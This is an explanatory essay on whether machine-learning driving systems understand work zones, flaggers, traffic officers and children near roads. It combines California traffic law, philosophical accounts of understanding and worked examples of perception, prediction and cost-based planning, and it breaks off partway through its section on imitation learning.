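# Do machine-learning driving systems understand construction zones, traffic officers and children near roads?

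## What must a driver grasp at a construction zone, before a traffic officer, or near children?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving, within set limits and without a human driver. The California DMV, which issues permits for such vehicles, uses the term whether or not someone sits in the driver's seat. Companies such as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, now use these systems to carry passengers on public streets in several US cities. The systems learn much of their driving from recorded data, and they do well on ordinary roads. Many of their best-known mistakes happen in construction zones, at junctions where a person directs the traffic, and on streets with children on or beside them. These mistakes contribute to a long-running argument about whether such systems understand what is in front of them or only predict from patterns, and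 whether the difference matters.

A hypothetical street in California has one lane in each direction, a solid yellow line between them, and a school a block away. A crew has dug up the right-hand lane. Orange cones close it off at a slant, so the only way forward is over the solid line and into the oncoming lane. Beside the first cone, a worker holds a pole with an eight-sided sign that reads STOP on the side facing an approaching car. After a van comes through from the far end, the worker turns the sign to show the car the other side, which reads SLOW, and beckons with the free hand. Just past the roadworks, a child of about seven stands at the kerb, looking at something across the road.

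None of this is exotic. A construction zone (US officials also say "work zone") is a stretch of road where cones, signs, barriers or workers temporarily replace the usual layout and rules. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the national standard for US road signs and markings, and FHWA's *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), one part of that standard, covers this very layout. Where two directions of traffic must take turns in one lane, the row of cones that guides cars into it should be 50 to 100 feet long, with a cone about every 20 feet. On the strength of half a dozen cones, then, a driver moves onto the wrong side of the road. (FHWA has since replaced the 2023 text with a revision dated December 2025, by a notice in the Federal Register (2026).)

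Most licensed drivers would get through in about a minute and forget about it. To do so, they have to recognize what is there, what it means, which rule now applies, and for how long. A driver can get any one of these wrong on its own. They might see the worker but misread the sign, read the sign correctly but believe the painted line still overrides it, or get all of that right and set off too soon.

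### What is there, and what it means

A driver must understand more than which objects are present, because part of a closed lane is often left empty on purpose. FHWA advises crews to keep a buffer between the traffic and the work, with no activity, vehicles or materials in it. A driver who went only by free space would treat the empty road behind the cones as open.

At a junction with a traffic officer, a driver must recognise that one of several people standing there is directing traffic. This is an example of manual traffic control, in which a police officer, a flagger (a road worker who controls traffic with a sign) or another authorised person directs traffic with gestures, signs or a vehicle. Near a school, a driver may need to notice a child partly hidden by a parked van.

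The driver must then read the flagger's free hand as well as the sign. Caltrans' *Flagger Control* (2026), the California transport department's version of the national rules, gives the sign's SLOW face two uses. To release waiting cars, the flagger holds SLOW toward them and beckons with the free hand. To slow moving cars, the flagger holds the sign the same way but does not beckon, and may move the free hand up and down with the palm lowered. Software that read the word correctly every time would still have only part of the message. California allows flags only in emergencies, and to let traffic go with one, the flagger lowers it out of view and beckons.

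In one-lane, two-way traffic control, Caltrans allows only uniformed police, and emergency responders at incidents, to direct traffic with hand movements alone. The California Highway Patrol's guide for officers describes the job simply as letting drivers and pedestrians know "what you want them to do". On that view, a gesture means whatever the officer wants it to mean, and a driver who has never seen a particular gesture can often still work it out from where the officer is standing and which cars are already moving.

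When a seven-year-old at the kerb looks across the road, a driver guesses what the child may do next from the child's age and gaze, or from a friend on the opposite pavement, and slows down because of that guess. Unlike a traffic sign, a child's look has no meaning defined in any traffic code.

### Which rule now wins

When traffic instructions conflict, the law gives priority to those of an official directing traffic. The standard international statement of this is the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention. Article 5 requires road users to follow signs, traffic lights and road markings even where these appear to contradict the general rules of the road, and it gives traffic lights precedence over signs that regulate priority. Article 6 requires road users to promptly obey authorised officials who are directing traffic, whose instructions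 override signs, lights, markings and the general rules.

The United States has not joined that convention, and its traffic rules are mostly a matter for the states. California reaches much the same order in pieces:

- Under section 21462 of the California Vehicle Code, drivers obey traffic lights unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise, or unless they have to do something else to avoid a collision or in another emergency.
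- Under section 21367, road crews may, with official approval, control traffic through or around their work. Disobeying the person who directs that traffic is unlawful, and so is ignoring the crew's signs, lights or other control devices.
- Under section 21100.3, drivers must also obey people whom a local authority has appointed to regulate traffic, provided these wear official insignia and are acting in the course of their duties.
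- Under section 21650, vehicles keep to the right half of the road, with an exception for when the right half is closed for construction or repair.

On the invented street, these provisions legally override the solid yellow line, which is still visible. The car may use the left side because the right is closed. It has to follow the cones because they are the crew's control devices, and it has to wait while the worker shows STOP. Under FHWA guidance, crews should remove or cover anything that contradicts the temporary path. On shorter jobs, permanent signs and markings may stay visible, but crews should add devices that emphasise the temporary path. Whoever is driving then has to resolve the contradiction.

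The difficult part is knowing who has authority to direct traffic. A flagger has authority over traffic around the works, and a local appointee needs the insignia. A passer-by who helpfully waves cars through a red light has no authority, though the wave may look identical to an authorised person's. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a November 2026 article on the car site InsideEVs, Hogan raises the passer-by case among several hypotheticals for driverless cars and argues that driving is a social behaviour as well as a matter of rules and infrastructure. The statutes support this view to a degree, because several of them depend on who a person is and what they are there to do.

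To protect children, section 22454 requires a driver approaching a stopped school bus from either direction to stop before passing it if the bus is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Drivers need not stop for a bus on the other side of a divided road, or of a road with at least two lanes each way, so an oncoming driver may have to count lanes to know whether to stop. The rule applies whether or not the driver can see a child, because most deaths of school pupils, according to the California Highway Patrol's school-bus manual, happen while pupils are getting on or off the bus or are near it.

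In California, the speed limit outside a school depends on whether children are present. Section 22352, as published by FindLaw, sets a limit of 25 mph past a school with a standard SCHOOL sign while children are going to or leaving it, during school hours or the noon recess. The limit also applies beside unfenced school grounds while children are using them. On a Sunday, the same sign may not change the limit. Under AB 382, the limit drops to 20 mph in 2031. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments AB 382* (2025) gives the bill's revised definition of "when children are present", which excludes children on school grounds if a fence, gate or other barrier separates them from the road. FHWA's figure for stopping sight distance, roughly how far ahead a driver must be able to see to stop in time, is 155 feet at 25 mph and 115 feet at 20 mph.

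However, no order of precedence settles what a driver should do about the child at the kerb. The worker's beckoning permits the car to enter the lane, but the child may still leave the kerb, and section 21462 itself allows whatever a driver must do to avoid a collision.

### How long it lasts

Some of these rules have a clear end point. FHWA defines a work zone as running from the first warning sign or flashing vehicle light to the END ROAD WORK sign or the last traffic-control device. A driver must wait behind a school bus until its lights and arm stop operating, which may not be when the last child is clear of the road.

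A person's instructions have less clear limits. Article 6 of the Vienna Convention recommends that national law treat an outstretched arm as a stop signal for everyone whose path would cut across the direction of that arm. It adds that the official may lower the arm after making the gesture, so the order evidently still applies once the arm is down. A camera image from two seconds later would look the same as one of an officer who had not yet given any instruction, but the cars on that side would still have to wait. The driver therefore has to remember the earlier gesture. Hogan's list includes a harder variant, in which the car loses sight of the officer altogether.

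In *ROADWork Dataset*, a collection of work-zone images from 18 US cities, Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) reproduce a real sequence very close to the invented one. A worker holds a STOP sign, a truck passes, and the worker switches to SLOW, meaning the road is open to the car with the camera. They comment that recognising the objects is not enough here, because the car also has to keep watching the details as they change and grasp the scene as a whole.

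### Why ordinary driving is poor preparation

Pattern-based prediction means producing an output, such as a label or a path, from regularities learned in past data. A system trained on a large amount of recorded driving will have processed many examples of cars staying to the right of a solid yellow line and going on green. Most of the time, these regularities are enough to drive by.

The first problem with construction zones is that they rarely appear in driving data. Ghosh and colleagues report that nuScenes, a public dataset widely used to train and test driving software, contains only 19 driven sequences with work zones. Companies with large fleets have far more work-zone footage, but it is bound to be a small share of their data too, since any vehicle spends only a small fraction of its time in work zones.

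More footage is of limited help because the sites differ so much. "Each TTC zone is different," FHWA writes of temporary traffic control (TTC) zones, and it describes conditions inside them as constantly changing and unexpected. Ghosh and colleagues counted 360 different wordings and 62 kinds of graphic on the temporary signs in their images. Some signs concerned only pedestrians or delivery vehicles, and police cars and barriers looked different from one city to the next. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, a dataset of motorway work zones, add that the rules also vary by country, including the colour of temporary lane paint.

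The rarity and variety of these scenes matter more because the usual driving habits are often exactly wrong in them. If an officer overrode one green light in every 10,000 (a made-up figure), a system that had learned nothing about officers and went on every green would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. Training usually adjusts a system to lower its average error, which would hardly fall in this example if the system learned what officers do. Developers can correct for this by collecting more such scenes and giving them extra weight in training, but first they have to know which scenes to look for.

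In principle, an operator could also keep its cars away from these situations. Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. The California Code of Regulations lists geographic area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day among these conditions. An operator can leave snow or motorways out of the domain. Construction is harder to leave out, since a crew can close a lane overnight on a street that the cars used the day before. Xie and colleagues point out that standard domains assume stable lane markings, predictable signs and uniform traffic flow, and that work zones violate all three assumptions.

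People also find these places difficult. Ghosh and colleagues cite 954 deaths in US work zones in 2021, nearly all presumably involving human drivers. So driving poorly in a work zone would not by itself prove that a machine lacks something every human driver has.

Hogan reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over their handling of closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. This was a software recall, in which a company formally reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, and fixes it with a software update while the cars stay in service.

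Such an update may give the system a better grasp of what officers and cones are for, or it may add a few thousand more examples to its stock of patterns, and someone watching from the pavement might not be able to tell which for a long time. This raises two questions, whether these systems understand such scenes at all and whether it matters. The first depends on what "understand" should mean, and there are rival accounts of that. As for the second, a passenger whose car stops for every flagger may reasonably not care what goes on inside it until it reaches a junction where someone is directing traffic in a way that nobody has recorded.

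## What would it mean for a machine to understand a road scene?

Companies that build driving systems have used the word "understand" for years. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, July 2015* (2015), a blog post written when the company was still a Google project, says the cars "understand the intentions of other vehicles on the road", such as changing lanes. The post also describes a car encountering a dog-powered skateboard. Nobody had programmed a response to one, but by the company's account the car understood that a person was there and how the person was moving, so it slowed down and left room. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, August 2017* (2017) says the cars understand that emergency vehicles behave differently from ordinary traffic, and gives the example of a car that stayed put at a green light while an ambulance crossed.

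Similar language appears in legal filings. Waymo filed a defect report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The company wrote that the software "determined that it may be impeding" a bus or another priority vehicle, and "then reasoned that it should proceed". Regulators tend to prefer "recognise". SAE J3016, the engineering standard from which NHTSA takes much of its vocabulary, lists detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events among the tasks of driving.

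The philosopher Robert Brandom's account of understanding helps show how much someone is claiming with a sentence like that. For Brandom (2018), understanding what people say means knowing what they have committed themselves to, what would entitle them to it and what would be incompatible with it. On the mildest reading, Waymo's ambulance sentence commits it only to cars that give way to ambulances, and a video of one doing so is reasonable initial evidence. On a stronger reading, the cars would also give way to an ambulance in unfamiliar colours and ignore a picture of one on a billboard, which one video does little to support. "Reasoned" sounds grander, but Waymo may have had better grounds for it, because its engineers had traced the fault to a particular intermediate result (this car is blocking a bus) that led the software to set off. None of these claims commits Waymo to the view that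 the car was aware of anything.

Philosophers and scientists have defended at least five accounts of what more "understanding" might require, and each implies a different test.

### Behaving as if it understood

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He compared this to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student "really understands something" or has learnt it like a parrot. In his example, the examiner asks a poet whether "a winter's day" would do in place of "a summer's day", and the poet answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the poet replies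 that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Someone who had only memorised answers could not keep up with such follow-up questions for long.

The equivalent on the invented street is to keep changing the scene. The worker puts the sign down and waves, the wind turns the sign round, or a second worker arrives and signals the opposite. Turing himself gave the example of a driver with a rule to stop at red and go at green, who may find both lights showing at once because of a fault. He agreed that no list of rules could cover every such case, but did not think this counted against machines.

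Turing's imitation game differs from a driving test because the interrogator may not demand practical demonstrations. A driving test consists almost entirely of them, and most driving systems cannot answer questions in words.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a version that needs no conversation. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one predicts from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its makers designed it to do, as people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett claims that if this last strategy reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs,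 and that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

An obvious objection is that this would count everything as having beliefs. Dennett considers a lectern that stays where it is because it "wants" to be at the centre of the civilised world. He excludes it because attributing that desire to it predicts nothing people did not already know. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate, but its "belief" that the room is cold hardly counts as one, because the same device could control the water level in a tank. Dennett then imagines giving it more ways to detect the temperature and respond to it, such as an eye that spots shivering occupants and the job of buying fuel. With each addition, the device fits fewer other roles, until its internal states can hardly be about anything except the heat in that room.

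A car that stops only because a detector has matched a red octagon is close to the simple thermostat. Another car might wait because of the sign, the worker's free hand, the cones and the van still coming through, and might keep waiting when any one of these is hidden. Saying that this car "believes the lane is in use" would predict a lot of its behaviour. We can read Waymo's recall report the same way. Anyone could predict that a car would move if it believed it was blocking a bus and had the goal of not blocking buses. Elsewhere in the report, Waymo switches to the design stance, explaining that a software release had changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, and that the fix changed which of two behaviours took priority.

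This account leaves open how much good behaviour is enough to count as understanding. A car may drive correctly through a thousand work zones using a method that fails in the next one, and a bystander could not tell from the successes that the method was unreliable. Dennett accepts that in some muddled cases there is no fact about exactly what someone believes. This may be true of a car that obeys most flaggers and drives past a few, but it gives a flagger little help in predicting whether the car will stop.

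### A model that can answer "what if"

On a second account, understanding depends on what happens between the camera and the steering wheel. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thinking works by modelling. In his view, a person translates outside events into symbols, derives new symbols from them, and translates the result back into events. An engineer can thus find out whether a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge. An animal that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to dangers before they arrive.

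Craik called the power to predict one of the most fundamental properties of thought, and said it is not unique to minds. His examples include Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations the way tides do. On his view, the complaint that a driving system "only predicts" does not show that it lacks understanding. One would have to ask whether it predicts using something that works the way the street does, and where the likeness breaks down, as he thought it must at some point in any model.

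Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, carried a related idea into machine learning. They argued that machines should build causal models that support explanation and understanding, instead of only solving problems of pattern recognition. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has given the most exact statement of what such a model should be able to do. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts questions into three levels:

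- Association, written P(y | x), concerns how likely y is when one observes x. If the worker's sign shows SLOW, how likely are the waiting cars to move?
- Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), concerns how likely y is if one makes x happen. If this car sets off now, will it meet a van coming the other way?
- Counterfactuals concern what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen. The car waited and the van came through. Would they have met if the car had gone?

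An answer at a higher level also settles the questions below it, but the reverse does not hold. Answers at the first two levels can differ widely, as an example with made-up figures shows. Suppose the worker shows STOP half the time, and a car that sets off meets oncoming traffic in 80 per cent of cases on STOP and never on SLOW. Human drivers nearly always obey the sign, so 99 per cent of the departures in recorded driving happen on SLOW. Only 0.8 per cent of recorded departures therefore meet oncoming traffic, which makes setting off look very safe. A system that ignored the sign and set off at random moments would meet oncoming traffic 40 per cent of the time.

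One can calculate the second figure from the recordings by weighting the risk under each face of the sign by how often the worker shows that face, then adding the results. In Pearl's notation, with z for the face of the sign, this is the sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z). The calculation is right only if the sign accounts for the link between drivers' decisions and the traffic, and Pearl argues that no number of passive recordings can establish this alone.

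In 2019 Pearl judged that most learning machines worked only at the level of association. He also acknowledged that planning software can learn about interventions by acting and observing the results, which a driving system can do in a simulator. Researchers have since asked driving models causal questions, so his judgment is best read as a challenge made in 2019.

A system can model the traffic well and still get an instruction wrong. Suppose the worker shows STOP, the software correctly predicts that no van is coming, and the car drives through.

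### Reasons and permissions

Brandom and the earlier American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that understanding means being able to handle reasons. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom compares a person who reports that a ball is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. Both respond reliably, but so does iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others. In Brandom's view, the parrot does not understand its response because it does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green" or as following from "That's scarlet". He holds that grasping a concept is the practical ability to tell what follows from applying it and what applying it follows from, so nobody can have just one concept.

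A worker's STOP sign means drivers must stop because the crew has authority over the lane. They must not go even if the lane is empty, but the same sign lying in the back of a truck doesn't require them to stop. Someone who could say the word "stop" without grasping any of these connections would understand it no better than a parrot does.

Sellars (1956), in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, added two demands. First, to follow a rule, an agent must act because it knows or believes that the circumstances are of a certain kind. Thunder regularly comes after lightning without following any rule. Second, a speaker who reports "This is green" and knows it by looking must also know that such reports are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions. To call something knowledge, Sellars wrote, is to place it "in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

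Some software attaches a confidence score to each detection and lowers it in fog. Before counting this as a step towards the second demand, Sellars would presumably have asked whether the software treats the score as a reason for anything or just uses it in the next calculation.

A test of this understanding would use scenes that look different but give the car the same reason to act. A system is at least sorting scenes by the right criteria if it stops for a paddle, a flag and an officer's raised arm but ignores the same gestures from a passer-by. If the system can also produce language, testers can ask it why it stopped, but a fluent answer is little evidence of understanding unless the car's movements depend on the reasons it gives.

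Brandom's account works very well for people, who can argue about their reasons, but less well for creatures that act sensibly and cannot argue. On his terms, a guide dog that refuses to lead its owner into the path of a car would have no concept of danger, and many people would find that hard to accept. Being able to give reasons also doesn't help a driving system that never detected the child behind the van.

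### Something to lose

A fourth group of philosophers holds that having something at stake in a scene is part of understanding it. A person who misjudges the child at the kerb may kill someone and will have to live with it. John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that people can tell what is relevant in a situation because they have bodies, needs and projects.

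In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished two kinds of intelligence. "Reckoning" is the calculation at which computers excel, including those that learn from data. "Judgment" is dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and appropriate to its situation. In her tribute *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell quotes his condition for a system to take something to be an object in the world at all. There must be a right and a wrong for the system, and "that difference must matter, to it". She agrees with him that present systems fail this condition, because in her view they have no self for which anything is at stake. Smith said he was terrified that people would rely on reckoning in situations that require judgment.

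It is hard to say what would count as evidence that a driving system cares about what happens on the road. Engineers can train driving software to avoid simulated collisions by penalizing them heavily. Smith would not accept a penalty term as caring, but he gave no way to measure when a system starts to care. One might look for a system that checks its own interpretation of the street without being told to, for instance by edging forward to see whether the shape at the kerb is a child or a poster, but a designer could build in that habit too.

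*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), a review essay on Smith's book, objects that his notion of judgment is highly idealised and settles less than he supposed about when to use AI. Driving supports this objection, since a man reading a text message at 40 mph has a great deal at stake and still does not see the flagger.

### Meaning for the machine itself

The last and most demanding account comes from John Searle, the American philosopher who devised the Chinese room thought experiment. He held that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program handles symbols by their form alone. In his view, the symbols have meaning only because people give them one, as with the letters on the worker's sign, while a driver's thought that the lane is closed has intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. Searle closely tied intrinsic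 meaning to consciousness.

The demand is older than Searle. Turing quotes a 1949 lecture by Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, who would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and "know that it had written it". Turing replied that, taken strictly, this standard also makes it impossible to know that other people think, since one would have to be them to find out. People avoid this difficulty by following what he called a polite convention that everyone thinks. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think the mystery had to be solved before testing a machine.

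In a passage that Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett wrote that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious. Searle's supporters would say that being an intentional system is not the same as understanding. Their account may well capture what many people mean by "understanding", but it has almost no bearing on driving, because on their account two cars could always behave identically around traffic cones even though only one understood them.

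### The five accounts at the row of cones

The table applies each account to the invented street, with its closed lane, its worker and its child at the kerb.

| What the account asks for | What evidence could show it | Can driving tests reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate behaviour: the car waits at STOP, crosses the solid line on SLOW and slows for the child | Long records from unfamiliar work zones, including scenes varied on purpose to defeat a memorised response | Yes, though only for the kinds of scene that testers think of or cars happen to meet |
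| A what-if model: the system can work out what the van would do if the car set off now | Tests that change one thing, such as the face of the sign, and check the new plan; inspection of the system's internal predictions | Partly; a simulator can replay the scene with changes, but some of the evidence lies inside the software |
| Grasp of reasons: the system treats STOP as binding because of who holds the sign and why | The same response to scenes that share a reason but look different; explanations that match what the car does | Partly; tests can show the right pattern of responses, but philosophers may still dispute whether it amounts to having reasons |
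| Something at stake: it matters to the system whether the child is really there | None that people agree on; perhaps unprompted checking of its own mistakes | Hardly; designers can build in careful behaviour without settling whether anything matters to the car |
| Conscious or intrinsic meaning: the sign means something to the system itself | None from behaviour alone; perhaps an accepted theory of consciousness, if there were one | No |

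Even the first row is less simple than it looks. A human driving test lasts well under an hour, and the examiner infers a great deal from it. If a human candidate gives way properly to one pedestrian, the examiner can safely assume that they will also give way to one in a yellow coat, and does not test it.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe how such a bet can fail with a machine. One research group tested whether a language model called BERT could choose the statement that fitted an argument, and it came close to human scores. The group also found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to give away the answer. When they removed these clues from the test, BERT did little better than guess. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In a work zone, a driving system might take a similar shortcut by following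 the car in front, which works well only when there is a car to follow.

### Understanding part of a scene

Philosophers who study knowledge mostly treat understanding as a matter of degree. For Catherine Elgin, it concerns a whole subject matter more than single facts, can be broader or deeper, and can rest on simplifications that are not strictly true. Stephen Grimm ties it to grasping how things depend on one another, so that someone who understands can tell what would change if something else did. Henk de Regt, writing about science, argues that whether a theory is intelligible depends partly on the skills of the people who use it. All three would allow that a learner driver can understand roundabouts a little and not yet understand motorways.

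*Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a single framework for defining precisely what it means for a machine to understand something, which people can adapt by varying the questions, the answers and the explanations. For a car, the questions are scenes and most of the answers are movements. A system might do well at judging where the cones lead, fairly well at interpreting a worker's sign, and badly at judging how long an officer's order lasts after the officer's arm comes down. Whether the system understands construction zones would then have a sensible answer, but it would depend on the situations the system needs to handle, just as whether someone speaks French depends on the conversation they need to have.

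Some of the five accounts allow for degrees of understanding more easily than others. Good behaviour, causal models and mastery of reasons can all develop gradually, as Dennett's thermostat does. It is less clear that a machine could be slightly conscious of a traffic cone. The word "understand" can also be defined only so precisely. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a note from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that terms like "belief" have meaning only within approximate theories, and that demands for a definition that fits every imaginable case unfairly destroy them.

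AI researchers have not agreed on a definition of understanding either. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Of those surveyed, 51 per cent said yes and 49 per cent said no. Today's much stronger models would not necessarily have settled the question, because it already assumed enough data and computing power. Some of the disagreement must have been about what "understand" means.

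Part of that dispute does not apply to cars. Critics of language models often complain that the models are trained only on words. Mitchell and Krakauer use the example of "tickle", a word people understand by linking it to a sensation rather than to another word. A driving system at least has cameras pointed at the street, though Searle would not have thought cameras enough for understanding.

Mitchell and Krakauer's own description of human understanding is closest to the second account. They base it on concepts, meaning internal models that include causal knowledge and let people generalise, reason about what might have happened and explain themselves to others. They also allow that statistical correlations on a vast scale might amount to a new, non-human form of understanding.

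"The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models" says AI researchers generally agreed until recently that driving systems do not understand the eye contact and body language drivers and pedestrians use to avoid accidents. Seven years before the paper, Waymo had written that its cars understood the intentions of other vehicles. Both statements could have been true, despite their apparent contradiction. Waymo backed its claim with things its cars had done, such as giving a skateboarder room. The paper pointed to unpredictable errors and poor generalisation, which a few successful encounters could not rule out.

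## How does a driving system get from sensor data to a decision?

In the classic design, one program works out what is around the car, a second uses that information to estimate where other vehicles will go next, and a third uses those estimates to decide where the car should go. Engineers call these jobs perception, prediction and planning, and Motional's *DriverlessEd Chapter 7* (2023), a robotaxi company's guide for the public, explains driverless cars in these terms. A company that says its cars understand what another vehicle intends is usually talking about the prediction program.

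Newer systems use one or a few large neural networks for most of the processing. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set automatically during training. The older chain is still the best place to start, because every step in it produces output that an engineer can examine.

### What is around the car

Cameras pick up the word on a sign or the colour of a light. Lidar measures distances by timing laser pulses, and radar measures how fast things are moving, even through rain or fog. Perception software combines the readings into a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a speed. Motional, which gives its system's range as about 300 metres, uses a trained algorithm to separate objects the car must attend to, such as trucks, from those it can ignore, such as walls.

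In the classic design, engineers choose the labels and the network learns from examples how to apply them. If the only label for people is "pedestrian", the worker and the child on the invented street get the same label, and no later step can tell them apart. Engineers can add a label for flaggers, or a field for which face of the sign is showing, but only for distinctions they have thought of. In December 2025 Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the newsletter Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

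Many systems also store a map of lanes, kerbs, crossings and traffic lights, which helps when snow hides the lane markings. In a work zone, the map is the part most likely to be wrong, since it may show the street as it was before the crew arrived. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company treats the map as one more input, a kind of memory that frees computing power for new features such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The post does not explain what the software does when a row of cones conflicts with the map.

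After a driving system detects traffic cones, it has to work out what boundary they form. Older systems often did this with a rule written by an engineer. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such rule, which draws an outline round a group of work-zone objects the way a rubber band fits round pegs. If cones line both sides of an open lane, the outline can enclose the lane as well, and the software then reports a blocked road even though it detected every cone correctly. The paper also describes a system that switches between following the map, the lane markings and the edge of the work zone. Engineers can read and check its rules, but the car has to identify the right mode first.

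### What the others will do

Prediction software estimates several possible futures for each moving object and gives each future a probability. On the invented street, it might give a 90 per cent chance that the van keeps coming and a 10 per cent chance that it pulls over. Motional's software revises its predictions ten times a second.

Predicting what road users will do next suits machine learning because every recording of traffic already shows what each vehicle did next. Slides by Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, describe a 2023 research model called MotionLM that handles traffic much as a language model handles text. It treats a trajectory (a path and its timing) as a sentence and small movements as the words. The model forecasts several road users together, so what one does can affect the forecast for another.

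A prediction network could learn that waiting cars stay put while a worker shows them the STOP side of a sign. It would then forecast a lower probability that the queue will move, though the software might contain no separate entry for the worker's instruction or authority.

### Choosing the cheapest path

The planner is the part of the system that chooses the car's own trajectory. A common method is to generate many candidates, give each a total cost, and take the cheapest:

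J(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + … + wₙcₙ(τ)

Here τ (the Greek letter tau) is one candidate trajectory. Each c measures one undesirable thing about it, such as delay, hard braking or the chance of a collision, and there are n of these in all. Each w is a weight that sets how much that thing counts, and J is the total. Predictions enter through the costs. If the software puts the chance of hitting the child at 2 per cent on a fast trajectory, and a collision with a person has a weight of 1,000, that term adds 20 points, and a slower trajectory may come out cheaper. (These figures are made up, as are those in the next example.)

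Engineers choose which factors the planner considers. They can set the weight of each factor by hand or have a program adjust the weights until the planner's choices resemble those of human drivers.

Suppose a road has two lanes in the car's direction, and a row of cones closes the right-hand one. The car is in the left lane behind a street sweeper moving at walking pace. Someone has knocked over a cone, leaving a gap wide enough to drive through, and the closed lane beyond it is empty. The planner compares two trajectories. Following the sweeper adds 12 seconds of delay. Cutting through the gap and overtaking in the closed lane adds only 2 seconds but requires a sharp swerve. For each trajectory, the planner adds up penalties of 1 for each second of delay, 2 for a swerve and 20 for driving in a closed lane. It multiplies the closed-lane penalty by the estimated chance that the lane really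 is closed. A collision penalty adds nothing to either total, because there is nobody in the closed lane to hit.

| Case | Estimated chance that the lane is closed | Weight on closed lanes | Cost of following | Cost of cutting through | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working as intended | 0.9 | 20 | 12 | 2 + 2 + 18 = 22 | Follows the sweeper |
| Missed cones | 0.1 | 20 | 12 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Enters the closed lane |
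| Wrong weight | 0.9 | 5 | 12 | 2 + 2 + 4.5 = 8.5 | Enters the closed lane |

When perception misses the cones beyond the gap, the row seems to end there, and the estimated chance of a closure drops to 0.1. With the wrong weight, the car enters the closed lane even though perception puts that chance at 0.9. Without the closed-lane term, the penalty is 4 for cutting through and 12 for following, so the car enters the closed lane whenever the weight multiplied by the estimated chance is less than 8. A bystander's video would show the same swerve in both cases. If an engineer blamed the cone detector and trained it on another 10,000 pictures of cones, that would do little for a car with the wrong weight.

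A mistake about the sweeper could have the same result. If the software classified it as a parked vehicle and estimated a 40-second delay, cutting through would have a lower penalty than waiting, at 22, even with the right weight and every cone detected.

These faults also differ under the accounts of understanding in the last section. A car that missed the cones lacked an adequate model of the street. A car with the wrong weight represented the lane as closed but gave the closure no more weight than a few seconds of delay. Brandom ties a concept to what follows from applying it, so he could reasonably call the second fault the worse failure to grasp what "closed" means.

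Engineers can take a rule out of the sum and instead reject every trajectory that breaks it, however long the resulting delay. But a work zone suspends ordinary rules. On the invented street, a planner that could never cross a solid yellow line would stay stopped at the first cone even as the worker waved it forward. It would need an exception for lanes that a crew has redirected, and it could apply that exception only if an earlier step had recorded the redirection.

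### Copying human drivers

Writing costs by hand gets harder as the number of situations grows, so developers increasingly train a network to copy recorded human driving. This is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, training adjusts the network to make the following number, the imitation loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log p_θ(τᵢ | oᵢ)

The symbol θ (theta) stands for all the network's parameters and N for the number of recorded moments. For moment i, oᵢ is the sensor data and τᵢ is the trajectory the human driver then took. The term p_θ(τᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability the network gives to that trajectory given that sensor data, and Σ means adding up the logarithms of these probabilities for all N moments. The loss is low when the network gives high probability to the trajectories the human drivers took.

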